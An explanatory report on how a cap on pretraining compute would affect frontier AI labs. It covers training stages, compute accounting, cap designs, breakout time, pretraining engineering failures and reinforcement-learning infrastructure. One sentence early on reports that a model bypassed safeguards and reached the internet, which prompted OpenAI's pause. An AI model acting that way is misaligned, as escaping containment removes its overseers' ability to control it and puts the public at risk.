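# Post-training existing frontier models under a cap on pretraining compute

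## Pretraining, post-training and compute caps

A compute cap is a limit on the computing that a developer may use to train an AI model. Researchers have proposed international caps, none of which is in force, to slow or stop work on frontier models, the most capable of their day. Some proposals would let developers keep the models they have already trained.

Once a cap on pretraining compute takes effect, a laboratory may not start another large pretraining run, the long first run in which a model acquires most of its general knowledge. It still has a frontier model, the engineers who trained that model, and a cluster of thousands of chips joined by a fast network so that they can work on a single computation. The questions are what the engineers may keep doing with the model and what they will still be good at in a few years.

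What the team can still do depends largely on how the rules treat post-training, which covers any later training that changes the model. If the rules don't limit post-training, the team could spend years running large training jobs on the same chips as pretraining, with much of the same software. If the rules count it strictly, the team may be able to do little more than run the model for customers. Whether post-training would keep anyone in practice for pretraining depends on how similar the two kinds of work are.

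A small, voluntary version of a limit on pretraining arose in late 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to work on security and alignment, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* The delay was too short for staff to lose their pretraining skills, but it applied specifically to pretraining. OpenAI had announced a broader pause in September, when it stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models after one of them bypassed safeguards and reached the internet. That pause appears to have covered post-training too.

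### The stages of training

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Pretraining starts with these set to random values. Software splits text into tokens, pieces roughly the length of a short word, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. Repeating this for trillions of tokens takes weeks or months on a large cluster. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is a poor assistant and may well respond to a question with a list of further questions.

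Continued pretraining applies the pretraining procedure to an existing model, using a large new body of data such as program code or text in another language. Developers also call it mid-training when it falls between pretraining and post-training. It uses the same method as pretraining but, like post-training, happens after the original pretraining run, which makes it awkward to write a rule about either stage.

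In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts paired with good answers, written by people or other models, and train the model to predict those answers token by token. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, but the dataset is far smaller and much more carefully chosen. After this stage, the model answers questions instead of continuing them.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, or rollouts, so it needs none to copy. Something scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more probable. Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. The model generates eight answers, each with its working. Two give the right answer, 47. Most of the other six add the 33 multiples of 3 to the 20 multiples of 5, which counts six numbers (15, 30 and so on) twice. A checking program gives 1 for a right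 answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average score is 0.25. One common method then subtracts the average from each score, which leaves +0.75 for each right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. The software uses these numbers as weights in the update, which makes the tokens in the two right answers more probable and the tokens in the other six less probable.

The update favoured working that happened to subtract the numbers counted twice, though nobody had shown the model how to do this. If all eight answers had been right, or all eight wrong, every difference from the average would have been zero and the update would have changed nothing, so developers look for problems that the model solves some of the time.

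Repeating this procedure over many problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, produces a reasoning model, which generates long working, often with false starts and corrections, before its final answer. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first well-known example. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made its reasoning model R1 by post-training the base version of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. Reasoning models matter for caps because they showed that a developer could gain a lot of capability without pretraining a new model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Its plan relies on AI progress requiring huge amounts of computing, but it counts o1 and its successors among the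 early signs that this may change.

### Counting the arithmetic

Compute caps are usually set in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for scientific work. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training, while chip speed is measured in FLOP per second.

For pretraining there is a standard estimate:

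training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from two passes through the model. Predicting a token takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2. Working out how to change each parameter afterwards takes about twice as much computation, which adds 4. For example, a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues give the same total for DeepSeek-V3, which they place near the state of the art in August 2025.

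Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Real training runs reach only a fraction of that peak, called utilisation. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would finish the run above in about nine days. Sixteen H100s, which MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts at roughly the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, would need about fifteen years. This gap makes compute attractive to treaty writers, because a prohibited run needs a lot of expensive hardware, which inspectors can look for.

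The estimate is rough. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so only that fraction goes into the formula. The formula leaves out the extra compute needed for very long texts, and it covers one finished run, not the earlier failed attempts and small experiments. It fits reinforcement learning even less well, because the chips spend much of their time generating answers, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, before any update.

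A given number of FLOP also does not produce a fixed level of capability. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on training compute would not by itself pause AI development, even if it were set below the amount developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, what took 3 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 3.3 × 10^23 two years later. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that as the requirement falls, more actors become able to break an agreement, and a given policy eventually stops working. For this reason, the MIRI draft restricts research as well as training runs.

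### What a cap would cover

The proposals differ widely in severity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes limits on the size of new training runs, which could be mild enough only to slow developers or strict enough to stop them. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) favour an eventual "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems. The moratorium might have to last for decades, which would put skills at risk in a way that Anthropic's six weeks did not.

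A limit could also measure something other than compute. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified level of capability appear in a given jurisdiction. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Perplexity is closely tied to what pretraining optimises, so a limit based on it might track pretraining better than it tracks reinforcement learning.

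A retained model is one that its developer trained before the cap took effect and may keep and use. Some people who want a pause would not allow this for the strongest models. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, leans towards destroying the weights of several of them, including GPT-6. The MIRI draft would let existing models keep running, partly because many developers have published their weights, which no authority could recall.

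If developers keep existing models under a cap, the cap needs a rule for counting further training on them. Suppose a model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, and a laboratory wants to use another 2 × 10^23 on reinforcement learning. A pretraining-only cap would not count the new run. A separate post-training limit would apply to each run individually, so it would count only the 2 × 10^23. A cumulative cap would count all the compute that developers have ever used to train the model, for a total of 3.2 × 10^24. If that cap were 10^24, pretraining alone would already have put the model over it.

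None of this has been put into practice. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these steps have no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI work. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that President Trump said in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, while Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development.

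### Why the know-how matters

Suppose a cap holds for some years and the parties then decide to relax it. Finke describes a lawful exit as a series of increases, in which the limit rises when an agreed condition is met, and a high enough limit amounts to none. A laboratory whose engineers had stayed in practice could use the new allowance almost at once, while one whose engineers had moved on would first have to relearn the work, probably by ruining some expensive runs. People who want a careful restart therefore have some reason to want experienced engineers involved. Finke also raises a less comfortable case, in which the agreement has a fixed end date and developers who are confident that nobody will renew it can spend the remaining time preparing to expand.

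The same skill shortens breakout time, the time a party would need to build a prohibited model after deciding to break or leave the agreement. *AI breakout time* takes the idea from the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least one year away from a bomb. The post recommends a minimum of two to three years for AI, so that governments still have about a year to react if the estimate is badly wrong. A state needs people who can run a very large pretraining job whether it breaks out or restarts lawfully, and it is hard to see how an agreement could preserve the skill only for lawful restarts.

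A party that keeps its word also needs to retain its pretraining skill, because it may have to respond if the other side cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries in which each would respond to a secret advance by resuming development. The pause holds only while each side has time to respond, and that time shrinks as both sides' stocks of chips grow. In the paper's illustrative example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position if it cheated at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it cheated two years in. Cooperation stops being worth its monitoring costs at month 18.9. Loss of skill would slow both the cheat and the country trying to respond. The danger arises if one side quietly keeps a pretraining team in practice while the other side's team lapses. Allowing everyone to do post-training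 openly could narrow that difference, provided the skills carry over to pretraining.

These authors mostly treat skill as given. Gan's model follows compute, capability and safety knowledge, with no separate term for the engineers' experience. The LessWrong post defines breakout time for "a skilled team with capacious resources", and the ways it discusses to lengthen that time are fewer chips and weaker permitted models. Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, a figure taken from the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date. Leaving out pretraining skill matters only if it fades and a state can't quickly hire it back. In that case, breakouts and lawful restarts would both take longer than these methods suggest. This is plausible because few people are involved. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to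 contribute to frontier AI research.

Some of the know-how may survive in the retained models. *AI breakout time* argues that current models already speed up work on their successors by helping researchers fine-tune systems and improve training pipelines. This is a large part of its case for destroying the strongest models. Anthropic evidently takes the effect seriously. Business Standard reported that, along with its delay, the company introduced an experimental rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making later models more capable. A team that had not pretrained a model for three years would still have a retained model to help it, but how far that would make up for lost practice is unknown.

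## The engineering skills that frontier pretraining requires

Engineers on a pretraining team have to settle the design of a run that costs too much to repeat, keep it running on thousands of chips, and work out what is wrong when the model stops learning as it should. Outsiders know this work mostly from technical reports, which leave a lot out. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, complains in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) that published research shows only what worked and omits the late-night debugging.

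### Splitting one model across thousands of chips

Meta documented its Llama 3 run unusually well. The largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on up to 16,384 H100s. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take 810 gigabytes, while an H100 holds 80. The optimiser, the part of the training software that decides how far to move each parameter, also keeps records of its own. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, put the memory for the common Adam optimiser at six times that of the weights. That makes about 5,700 gigabytes, which would fill 71 chips before any of them had room to work. Engineers therefore have to divide the model, and they combine several ways of doing it:

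- **Data parallelism** gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different share of the text. After every step, the groups average their gradients (the changes that their share of the text calls for), so all the copies stay identical.
- **Tensor parallelism** splits a single large matrix of parameters, so several chips each do part of one multiplication.
- **Pipeline parallelism** puts successive layers of the model on different chips, which pass results along like stations on an assembly line.
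- **Expert parallelism** is for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The experts sit on different chips, and the software sends each token to the right ones.

Llama 3 has no experts, so Meta used the first three methods and added context parallelism, which divides long texts between chips.

Dividing a model across a pipeline of chips leaves some of them idle, because the later chips wait for the first results and the earlier ones wait at the end. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the ratio of idle time to useful time as (P − 1) / (V × M), where P is the number of chips in the pipeline, V is the number of stages on each chip and M is the number of small batches. With four chips, two stages on each and ten small batches, the ratio is 3/20, or 15%. More small batches would reduce the ratio, but the total batch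 size limits how many there can be. Meta also took one layer off both the first and last chips, because they had the extra work of handling the model's input and output.

The chips share results through collective communication, in which every chip in a group sends and receives data, for example to add up gradients. Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links, so engineers usually keep it inside one server. Data parallelism tolerates more delay and can span the building. Since the group has to wait for its slowest member, one slow chip can hold up thousands, often with no symptom except slow communication. Meta's engineers wrote tools to pick out the suspicious exchanges. They also had to manage swings in power demand, because a data centre's power draw can change by tens of megawatts when tens of thousands of chips pause together.

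Dividing the work poorly among chips lowers utilisation. Meta reached 38–43%, and going from about 8,000 chips to 16,000 lowered its utilisation from 43% to 41%. Over 54 days, that difference equals about two and a half days of training. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance's MegaScale system reached 55.2% on 12,288 chips, though with a different model.

### Why failures multiply

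A single failed chip can stop the whole job. If each chip causes an interruption once every T hours on average, independently of the others, then N chips cause one every T/N hours. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or one every 3.1 hours. The often-quoted figure of 2.78 hours also includes 47 planned stops. T is therefore about 50,700 hours, or 5.8 years, for one chip with its share of the cables, servers and software. The table applies that rate to other cluster sizes.

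| Chips | Average time between interruptions | Chance of a full day without one |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 132 days | 99% |
| 1,000 | 2.1 days | 62% |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 0.04% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | practically none |

A university group with 16 chips could go months without having to recover from a failure. But the failure rate per chip varies a lot between clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a figure from Meta of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 chips, far shorter than the table would suggest. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that Meta's earlier model OPT-175B, whose engineers published their logbook in 2022, had over 40 interruptions in two weeks on 992 chips. That is about six times the Llama 3 rate per chip.

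The software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimiser's records from which training can resume, to limit the work lost in a failure. If a job saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and takes 10 minutes to restart, it loses an average of 25 minutes per failure, 15 in lost work and 10 in restarting. With a failure every 3.1 hours, the job loses about 13% of its time. On 100,000 chips, with a failure every half hour, it would make almost no progress.

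ByteDance responded by copying the training state to the memory of other machines after every step, which slowed training by less than 0.9%, and by keeping spare machines ready to join. Smaller teams do a simpler version. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 480-chip run that had hardware problems almost every week. The team kept four spare servers in addition to the sixty in use.

Software now does much of this work. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that developers usually restarted interrupted jobs by hand, but Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days. Meta's training made progress more than 90% of the time, and Wan and colleagues report up to 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 chips. A laboratory under a cap would keep this software, so simple recovery is probably not the skill most at risk.

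Training with new code still requires engineers. Wan and colleagues counted 175 incidents in their three-month run, which trained a conventional model, and 125 in a one-month run of a mixture-of-experts model, about twice as many per month. They attribute the extra incidents to custom optimisations that mixture-of-experts training often needs. Engineers also kept improving the code during both runs, and by the end utilisation was 1.25 times its starting level in the first and 1.58 times in the second.

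### One failure from symptom to restart

During training, the loss, which measures the model's prediction error, can suddenly become NaN ("not a number"), the value software returns for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero. The cause could be bad data, a bug in the code or a faulty chip, and the symptom alone rarely shows which. Illegal memory access can also have different causes. In one month of ByteDance's large jobs, 41 of the 62 such incidents came from users' code and 21 from the infrastructure.

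When a NaN appears, ByteDance's system suspends the job and runs standard tests on the chips and network. The tests may miss the fault, since Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only about 70% of the chips that silently produce wrong results. Next, every machine performs one training step on the same small model with the same input, and the system compares the outputs bit for bit. If they all match, the system restarts the job in case the fault was temporary. If the NaN comes back, it undoes recent code changes and tries again.

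If even that fails, the system replays a reduced version of the job on groups of machines. For example, with 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, the first replay uses six groups of consecutive numbers, and the NaN appears in the group containing machines 12, 13, 14 and 15. The second replay groups machines by their remainder after division by 6, and the NaN appears in the group containing 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 is in both groups, so the system replaces it with a spare and resumes training from a checkpoint.

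The replay works because its groups preserve much of the real job's communication pattern, while a simpler test might not trigger the fault. Resolving a NaN took 71 minutes on average, or about 11,400 chip-hours on 9,600 chips. But only 1.23% of failures in 19 large jobs needed the replay. An engineer would have to work on many large runs to see more than a few such cases, so this kind of diagnosis is hard to practise.

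### When training continues but goes wrong

Silent data corruption is harder to notice than a NaN because the chip returns a wrong but plausible number with no error message. The chips combine their gradients, so one bad value can reach every copy of the model. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models on faulty machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. Most of the errors were small, but some runs ended with different weights from those on healthy machines, and some had sudden jumps in the loss. Meta attributed only six of its 419 interruptions to silent data corruption, though other cases may have gone undetected.

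These jumps, called loss spikes, also happen on healthy hardware. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters. The paper counts a loss value as a spike when it differs from the median over a recent window, lasting 1% of the run, by more than five times the usual local variation. It reports spikes late in training as well as early, so a team needs to watch for them throughout the run.

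The engineer then has to decide whether to wait, skip some data, go back to an earlier checkpoint or change the model. *OPEN-1B* (2026) automatically skipped five steps whenever the overall size of the gradient exceeded 5, which happened twice in the run. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that going back to a checkpoint stopped the spikes only temporarily when training a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek eventually capped certain values inside the network and, after each spike, switched for a while to a different way of sending tokens to experts.

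Removing a loss spike can also harm learning. In small-model experiments, *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) traced most of the rise in loss during fast spikes to a few tokens with extremely high losses. Skipping as little as 0.2% of tokens eliminated the major spikes, but the model learned less well overall.

Large runs do not always have this trouble. Meta saw few loss spikes in Llama 3 and did not have to intervene. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports only one spike in an entire mixture-of-experts run and credits close monitoring of the optimiser and the experts. But a stable small run is weak evidence that a large one will be stable too. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) found that spikes increased with model size, batch size and learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Those models matched images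 with text, so the finding may not fully apply to language models.

Mixture-of-experts models can fail more gradually, as the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes. In the first few runs, the loss fell as expected and the experts shared the load fairly evenly. Then the load became increasingly uneven until some experts collapsed and the model stopped improving. Arcee's engineers lowered the learning rate and made two other changes, but the imbalance kept growing. They also added z-loss, a penalty that discourages extreme outputs, but a bug had set its weight to zero, so that run did not test whether z-loss would help.

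Low-precision arithmetic causes other errors. Chips are faster when they store numbers in 16 bits or fewer, but they also round more. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so a program that counts by adding 1 never gets past 256. Summing many small gradients can fail in the same way. Meta found several numerical problems by comparing the loss when it divided the same model among chips in different ways. It then kept the gradient sums in 32 bits.

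Some bugs appear only when a job uses several chips. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) introduced a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) reports that the model was doing worse than expected after the first trillion. The team had used tensor parallelism and given every chip the same seed, the number from which software generates random values, when each chip should have had its own. A test on a single chip would not have revealed the mistake, because it would have needed only one seed. The team restarted from the beginning, discarding about 6 × (3 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP of training.

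### Decisions before the run

The SmolLM3 team could tell that something was wrong because it had an expectation to compare with. For large runs, much of that expectation comes from scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss to its training compute. Engineers train a series of small models and fit a curve to the results. A common form is:

loss = E + A / C^α

Here C is compute, A and α are fitted constants, and E is the loss that remains even with unlimited compute, because text can't be predicted perfectly. Suppose E is 1.8 and runs of 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP end with losses of 3.00, 2.70 and 2.475. Subtracting E leaves 1.2, 0.9 and 0.675, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remainder by a quarter. Three more tenfold increases would reduce 0.675 to about 0.285, so the predicted loss for a run of 10^24 FLOP is about 2.08.

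Fitting the curve is easy enough, but making the small runs representative is harder, since a badly chosen learning rate at one size distorts the curve and ruins the prediction for a run a thousand times larger. *K2-Horizon* cites a finding that loss curves from different models line up when developers scale settings like the learning rate together with the training budget, and it describes runs set up this way. If a large run then departs from the shared curve, developers have an early warning that something may be wrong.

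Engineers also have to choose the data mixture, the proportions of web pages, code, academic papers and other sources. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the nonprofit institute Ai2, describes a pretraining mixture of 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text and tasks and then a stage for long documents. In *Olmix* (2026), Chen, Lo and colleagues developed a method for choosing mixtures, with measures designed for small-scale tests, and checked it at scale for Olmo 3. Engineers can also change the mixture during training. While training Llama 3, Meta added more non-English text and mathematics and cut back sources it had found to be poor.

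Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose in advance, such as the learning rate and batch size. When a model starts from random values, large early updates can make training unstable. Meta raised Llama 3's learning rate gradually over the first 8,000 steps, then lowered it over a schedule of 1.2 million steps. Meta also started with batches of 4 million tokens and doubled the batch size twice, the second time after 2.87 trillion tokens of training. Olmo 3 used largely the same hyperparameters as its predecessor, which leaves fewer new things that could go wrong.

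Changing the optimiser is riskier. Muon is a newer alternative to Adam, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI developed a variant called MuonClip for its Kimi K2 model. MuonClip limits the weights that determine how strongly tokens influence one another. *Musec* (2026) tested both on small models. At a high learning rate, MuonClip did better than Muon but still oscillated. The paper proposes a competing method, and its tests are weak evidence of how MuonClip behaves at Kimi K2's size. The training schedule also caused a spike in the tests. Every optimiser's loss jumped near step 400, when the schedule simultaneously raised the learning rate by 52%, doubled the batch size and widened the span of text the model could use.

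Settling such questions takes a lot of compute. According to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, the SmolLM3 team spent over 160,000 chip-hours on experiments and debugging, more than half as many as the final run used. A cap that stopped large runs but allowed small ones would still let engineers get some of this practice, but they could not check their predictions against a new frontier run.

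### OpenAI's account of GPT-4.5

In April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the pretraining of GPT-4.5 with three people who had worked on it, in one of the few public accounts of a run at that scale. According to quotations in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, preparation began about a year before training and included several very large trial runs. Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect, said GPT-4's training software would not have been enough, partly because no single cluster had enough chips, so the team had to train across several.

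The team started the run with known problems still unsolved. One was a crash that happened only once every hundred to thousand steps, which Tootoonchian called "very easy to dismiss", according to a page of annotated quotations titled *GPT 4.5*. The engineers were very experienced, but when they voted on the likely cause, the right answer got the fewest votes. The cause was a bug in a summing function in PyTorch, a widely used open-source library, which OpenAI's code called only in unusual cases. An engineer found it by reading through rarely used parts of the code, and fixing it also solved several problems that had seemed unrelated.

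Much of the daily work was watching curves. One team member said that when something looked very bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time. Engineers had to judge which alarms to act on, because stopping the run for every one would waste a lot of compute and ignoring them all would eventually mean missing a real fault. They probably can't learn that judgement without watching real runs.

Altman also asked what it would take to build GPT-4 again. Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pretraining, thought it would probably take five to ten people, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*. He pointed to GPT-4o, a model of similar ability that a much smaller team had trained with methods from the GPT-4.5 programme. His colleague Daniel Selsam added that just knowing something is possible makes it much easier. Altman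 contrasted Paino's estimate with an earlier effort that involved hundreds of people. Windows Central takes that effort to be GPT-4, but in Deciphr AI's transcript it is GPT-4.5.

The estimate was offhand, and the five to ten people would have had software that a much larger team had built. Still, it suggests that repeating an old run takes far fewer people than attempting a larger one. A laboratory under a cap might therefore need only a handful of experienced staff and well-maintained code to stay able to repeat its last big run. Staying able to attempt a larger run would be harder, since new chips and larger clusters bring problems that the old code was not built to handle.

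### Skills for comparison

The following twelve skills are the ones to compare with post-training.

1. Dividing a model among thousands of chips and keeping them all busy.
2. Tuning collective communication and finding the chips that slow down the rest.
3. Saving checkpoints and recovering from failures with little lost work.
4. Improving the speed of the training code during a run.
5. Telling hardware faults, including silent data corruption, from bugs.
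6. Judging whether a loss spike or odd trend needs action, and which action.
7. Finding errors caused by low-precision arithmetic.
8. Tracking down rare bugs that small tests do not reveal.
9. Choosing the data mixture for trillions of tokens.
10. Predicting the loss of a large run from small ones.
11. Setting the learning rate, batch size and other hyperparameters for a scale that the team has not tried before.
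12. Keeping the optimiser, and any experts, stable from random initialisation onward.

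## How fine-tuning and large-scale reinforcement learning on an existing model work

Supervised fine-tuning is the post-training method closest to pretraining, though engineers usually train the model to predict only the answers, not the prompts. They can use the same software for both. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using a single in-house program to update the weights of an open mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters during pretraining, continued pretraining and reinforcement learning.

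Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining. A set of 100,000 answers averaging 5,000 tokens comes to 500 million tokens, while Beam's pretraining used 23.8 trillion, about 48,000 times as many.

Reflection AI kept Beam's fine-tuning short. It had an earlier version of the model attempt some of the tasks it planned to use later, then trained Beam on the attempts that were correct and well done. This taught Beam how to lay out a conversation and call tools such as a search engine, and gave it some patterns of reasoning for reinforcement learning to build on. A team can even skip fine-tuning, as DeepSeek did when it trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning directly on a base model.

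### From a prompt to new weights

Reinforcement learning needs much more software around the trainer, because the model generates the training data during training. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) divide their system into three parts. Inference servers generate rollouts, a trainer updates the weights, and a small coordinating program sends rollouts to the trainer and new weights to the inference servers. They used up to 512 Nvidia H200 chips to post-train a 106-billion-parameter base model from another company, Z.ai, with this system.

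Each step begins with a batch of problems. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) mostly used 48 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 768 rollouts per update. The chips that generate the rollouts run the kind of inference software that companies use to serve customers, because it produces text much faster than training software. Inference software caches intermediate results for the text so far, so it doesn't have to reprocess a long conversation at every turn. Since the cache is stored on particular chips, the open system in RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) sends every turn of a rollout to the same chips, which gave a cache hit rate of 96% in a test run.

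Scoring a mathematics answer can be as simple as comparing two numbers, but a programming task needs an environment in which the model can work. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes a set-up in which each rollout has its own container, an isolated set of files and programs that includes a copy of the code to be worked on. The model runs commands and edits files there for at most 300 turns and one hour. A test suite then typically determines the score.

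Beam's training needed new containers faster than one cluster's control software could start them, so Reflection AI spread them over more than 20 clusters in four regions. The company collected several million tasks to run in the containers, drawing on open-source code, vendors and its own task-generating software. It kept nearly one million of the hardest and most reliable.

With the scores in hand, the software computes an advantage for each rollout, which is how much better it did than other rollouts for the same problem. DeepSeek used a method for this called GRPO in R1. If a problem has G rollouts with scores r_1 to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is:

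A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / (standard deviation(r_1, …, r_G) + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. In the earlier counting problem, two of eight answers were right, so the mean was 0.25 and the standard deviation was 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the eight had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, so dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare successes. It is doubtful that this helps, since Khatri and colleagues found that dividing by each group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all performed about equally well.

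Choosing the problems mattered more in their tests. They left out any problem whose rollouts all had the same score, and stopped using a problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time. Each change raised the level at which performance plateaued. Senghaas and colleagues sort problems into easy, normal and hard pools by the model's success rate, and draw from the pools in proportions they can adjust during the run.

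The trainer then updates the weights, dividing the model among its chips much as in pretraining. Long rollouts take up a lot of its memory. Senghaas and colleagues could at first train on texts of up to 48,000 tokens, but some of their environments needed at least 64,000. They tried splitting each text between chips, which allowed much longer texts but made the model less accurate. Then they moved about 18 gigabytes of intermediate results per text into the servers' ordinary memory, which raised the limit to 72,000 tokens with almost no loss of speed.

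Finally, the generators need the new weights. Beam's weights take up about 934 gibibytes. The trainer and the generators divide them among chips differently, so the software has to rearrange them on every transfer. Reflection AI copies the weights from the trainer's memory without first saving them to disk. Some generators pass copies on to others, and each generator checks what it has received before using it.

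The same setup can train a model without a grader through distillation, in which a model learns to match another model's token probabilities. Reflection AI used reinforcement learning to make two versions of Beam, one for reasoning and long tasks and one for conversation and safety, then merged them by distillation. The model being trained generated its own rollouts, and for each one the software picked one of the two versions to supply the target probabilities. On two software-engineering tests, the merged model scored lower than the reasoning version on DeepSWE (40.2% against 43.4%) but higher on SWE-Bench Pro (67.1% against 62.2%).

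### Idle chips and stale rollouts

The simplest schedule is synchronous. The system generates a batch of rollouts, trains on it, sends out the new weights and starts again. Training can't begin until the slowest rollout finishes, and rollouts vary widely in length. Beam's median rollout took about 12 minutes, but roughly 2% took longer than an hour. If these long rollouts were spread at random, a batch of 100 would contain at least one 87% of the time. About one training step in five used a rollout that had taken more than six hours, and a synchronous system would have had to wait for it.

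Assigning more chips to generation doesn't necessarily stop it from taking up most of the time. *PEARL* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on software-engineering tasks with four times as many chips generating as training, and generation still took 81.8% of the total time.

Most large systems are therefore asynchronous, with separate chips for generation and training that work at the same time. In the basic version, the generators produce the second batch with the old weights while the trainer is still learning from the first. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), trusted central machines did the training while untrusted machines elsewhere generated the rollouts. In newer systems, the generators pause partway through a rollout, load the new weights and continue the same text, so one rollout may come from several versions of the model.

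*MOLT* (2026), which describes a framework for this kind of training, reports that asynchronous training was 2.40 times faster than synchronous training. Khatri and colleagues compared two asynchronous designs. In one, the generators made a large batch and the trainer used it for several updates. In the other, the generators ran continuously and loaded new weights as soon as they were ready. Both designs reached about the same final performance, but the continuous one needed less compute to reach it because fewer chips sat idle.

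The drawback is staleness, meaning that the trainer learns from text that an older version of the model produced. Khatri and colleagues got the best results when they let the trainer run up to eight updates ahead of the generators. In Beam's run, the average token was five versions old. The largest source of staleness was that rollouts for the same problem progressed at different speeds. This is hard to avoid because the software can't compute group-relative advantages until every rollout in the group is finished.

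A badly balanced system wastes chips without producing an error message. RadixArk's system puts finished groups in a buffer and reports the buffer's length at every step. If the buffer is always empty, the generators are too slow. If it is always full, the trainer is too slow, and groups grow stale until the system discards them. Engineers have to rebalance the system whenever the tasks change. During Beam's run, Reflection AI raised and lowered the number of simultaneous rollouts, changed the size of the trainer several times, and used between 3.9 and 5.4 generating chips for every training chip.

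At its largest, Beam's reinforcement learning system used about 10,500 chips, 8,576 for generation and 1,920 for training. Pretraining used only 6,144, but the 1,920 chips that updated the weights during reinforcement learning were less than a third of that number.

Teams also limit the length of rollouts. When reasoning ran too long, Khatri and colleagues cut it off by inserting a message that time was up, and the model then had to give its answer. Reflection AI set a token budget for each rollout and gave shorter correct answers a slightly higher score.

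### When the trainer and the generators disagree

The generating and training programs compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, even with identical weights. The generator produces an answer one token at a time, while the trainer processes the whole answer at once, and the two add numbers in different orders and round them differently. This training-inference mismatch biases the update, because the trainer treats the rollouts as samples from its own probabilities when they were sampled from the generator's.

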